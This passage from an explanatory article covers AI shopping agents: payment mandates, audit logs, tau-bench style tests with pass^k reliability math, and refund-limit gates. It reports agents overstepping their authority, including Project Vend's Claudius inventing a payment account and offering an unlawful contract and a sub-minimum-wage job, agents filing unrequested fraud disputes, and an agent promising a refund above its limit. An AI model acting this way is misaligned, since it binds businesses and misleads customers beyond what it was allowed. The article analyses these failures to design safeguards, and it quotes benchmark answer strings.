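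The specification also lets a merchant trust an approved agent provider instead of checking the user's own signature. The merchant then has the provider's assurance that the user agreed, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is about whether the provider's agent malfunctioned.

A mandate also doesn't show that the agent looked for the best offer, and it doesn't include promises the merchant's chatbot made outside the checkout. If a chatbot promised a ninety-day return period and the signed checkout doesn't include that term, the record proves the sale and the price, but the customer must prove the promise in another way. AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss, and it leaves the details of dispute resolution to others.

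### AP2 and its rivals

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. The first version had three mandates, for the user's intention, the shopping cart and the payment (*Agents of Commerce*), and some guides still describe all three. Version 0.2, which Eco dates to April 2026, has two mandates, each with an open and a closed form.

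AP2 works inside a commerce protocol, which handles catalogues and checkouts, but doesn't itself move money or place orders. Its designers made it compatible with one such protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol. OpenAI and Stripe have a competing standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which Zinc's *What Is AP2?* compares with AP2 and another protocol, MPP. These protocols are only partly rivals, because several can be combined, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. For consumers, it matters more whether a seller checks any proof of authority at all, since an agent that browses a shop's ordinary website can buy without presenting a mandate.

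### Logs as evidence of authority

Most agents don't produce mandates, so disputes about their authority will often depend on logs. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests recording what an agent did, when and why, partly because a firm may need to show that the user authorised the agent. Mathews and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can alter, and describe human confirmation steps as legal evidence in their own right.

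The model's explanation for a purchase is the least reliable part of the record. Mathews and colleagues caution that such explanations don't always reflect how the model reached its decision. The gate's entries are better evidence. They record that the limit was £100, the user pressed "confirm" at 14:02, and the screen showed a blue jacket at £95.

A log that only one side controls is easier to challenge than a record both sides have signed. A company can partly address this by sending the customer a copy of each confirmation when it is made. The log can also help the customer, since it records both the refund limit and any promise by the agent to exceed it.

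### Tests with simulated customers

Before launch, a company can test its agent on simulated customers. The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The original test gives an agent a written policy, a database, and tools for reading and changing the database. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

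In one of the 115 retail tasks, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper ones. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". There are also 50 airline tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a 2025 extension, τ²-bench, which added a telephone company whose customers have their own tools.

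An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, this is *p*ᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance over eight attempts is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

If eight customers make the same request, there is a 57% chance that the agent mishandles at least one. If the agent succeeded on 99% of attempts, the chance of it handling all eight correctly (pass^8) would be about 92%.

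To estimate pass^k, testers run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and calculate what share of the possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes. The formula is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%. They then average the result over all tasks.

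This average can be much higher than the overall success rate suggests. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of single attempts on Sierra's banking test. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^4 would have been 0.374⁴, or about 2%, but it was 20.6%. The model handled some tasks reliably and repeatedly failed others. Consistent failure is better for a company than random failure, because the company can identify the difficult requests through testing and send them to human staff.

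### The newest scores

Leading models regularly pass more than 80% of single attempts in the airline, retail and telephone tests, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. The harder banking test, which Sierra released in March 2026, has 97 tasks and 698 internal documents. On average, a task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls.

| Banking test | Best model | One attempt | All four attempts |
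|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis, latest | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not reported |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis adopted a version with corrected grading in August 2026.

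At launch, the best models passed only about 40% of tasks even when testers handed them the relevant documents, so finding the right document was only part of the difficulty. Sierra found that many models did what the task required but also took actions the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card. A gate would allow the dispute if it was within the rules, unless the gate also required the customer's confirmation.

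Artificial Analysis has since replaced the banking test in its general index with AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 tasks are private. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of the tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 32.1%. The tasks are office workflows in areas such as finance and support, so these scores don't predict how often an agent would mishandle a simple refund.

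*τ^τ-Bench* tests whether an AI system can build a customer-service agent after gathering the rules from a company's handbooks, emails and recordings, and sometimes by questioning a simulated client. The agents that Claude Opus 5 built passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for versions built by experts. Shi and colleagues found that the AI systems building the agents asked the client almost nothing and wrote tests that repeated their misunderstandings. A shop that lets an AI system build its customer-service agent should therefore have someone who knows its policies write the tests.

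### What the tests don't measure

The older scores need some caution. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Doing nothing can pass because the correct response in many tasks is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* release corrected many tasks, partly in response to an audit by Amazon.

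Public tests can also leak into the material an agent is given or trained on. The *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included test tasks. Shi and colleagues replaced every policy value in their airline and retail tests to stop models from recalling the policies from training.

Simulated customers are another weakness. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that they are unreliable substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how their behaviour differs from that of humans playing the customers in τ-bench tasks. A company can partly correct for this by basing its tests on its own past conversations.

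The most important gap for false commitments is that the original test checks only the database and a few required pieces of text. An agent could correctly refuse to enter a late refund, tell the customer that her money will arrive next week, and still pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a passing agent may have broken the policy, for example by processing a return without the customer's confirmation. *τ^τ-Bench* adds graders that assess some of the messages, but a company still has to read the conversations to learn how often its agent promises too much.

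### The shop that Claude ran

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an agent on real customers. Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with staff over the messaging service Slack.

In the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Staff persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and it gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it said it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. It also promised to deliver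 products in person.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost, and a new tool let Claudius collect payment before ordering. Claudius still couldn't pay suppliers, so a human had to make every purchase. Anthropic also told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its price quotes rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

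Anthropic considers the procedures one of its most effective changes. The experiment can't show how much they contributed, because the models, instructions and tools also changed, and staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

A second AI agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as chief executive, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks the two shared many blind spots, so an approval step needs a person or fixed rules.

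The improved shop still made offers that nobody had authorised. An engineer proposed locking in a price for a large quantity of onions in January, and Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, stopping only when a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A spending limit would not have stopped either offer, because both were only messages.

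### The promise above the limit

The shop with the £50 limit has the same problem. Suppose a customer asks whether she will get her money back if she posts the coat back from abroad, and the agent answers, "Yes, we'll refund the full £180." She pays £15 for postage. The gate then blocks the refund because it exceeds £50, and an employee rejects it because the coat was a sale item.

The limit stopped the £180 from leaving the shop's account, but it didn't cancel the agent's promise. A limit the customer didn't know about doesn't remove the agent's apparent authority, so she may be entitled to the refund, or at least to the postage she paid in reliance on the answer. The shop's log would prove that the shop had set a limit but hadn't told her about it.

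The shop has a better argument if the customer can see the agent's limit. Before she describes her problem, the chat window could state, "This assistant can approve refunds up to £50. A colleague decides on larger ones." A customer who has read this has less reason to treat the agent's "yes" to a larger refund as final. The notice is much less useful if the agent contradicts it.

The shop can also treat a promise as an action, so that the model may not offer a refund, discount or extension in its own words. The model has to request the offer from the gate, which checks it against the same rules as a payment. The gate then returns either an approved text with an amount and an expiry date, or a message that a colleague will decide. The customer with the sale coat would have received a refusal before she went to the post office.

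Software can catch many of the offers that bypass this step by searching the model's drafts for amounts and dates. It may miss "don't worry, you won't be out of pocket", so an agent still needs the checks used on a chatbot's answers. A blocked refund can be a warning that a promise got through, so the shop can send every such case, with the earlier conversation, to an employee who decides whether to honour the promise before the customer receives an automatic refusal.
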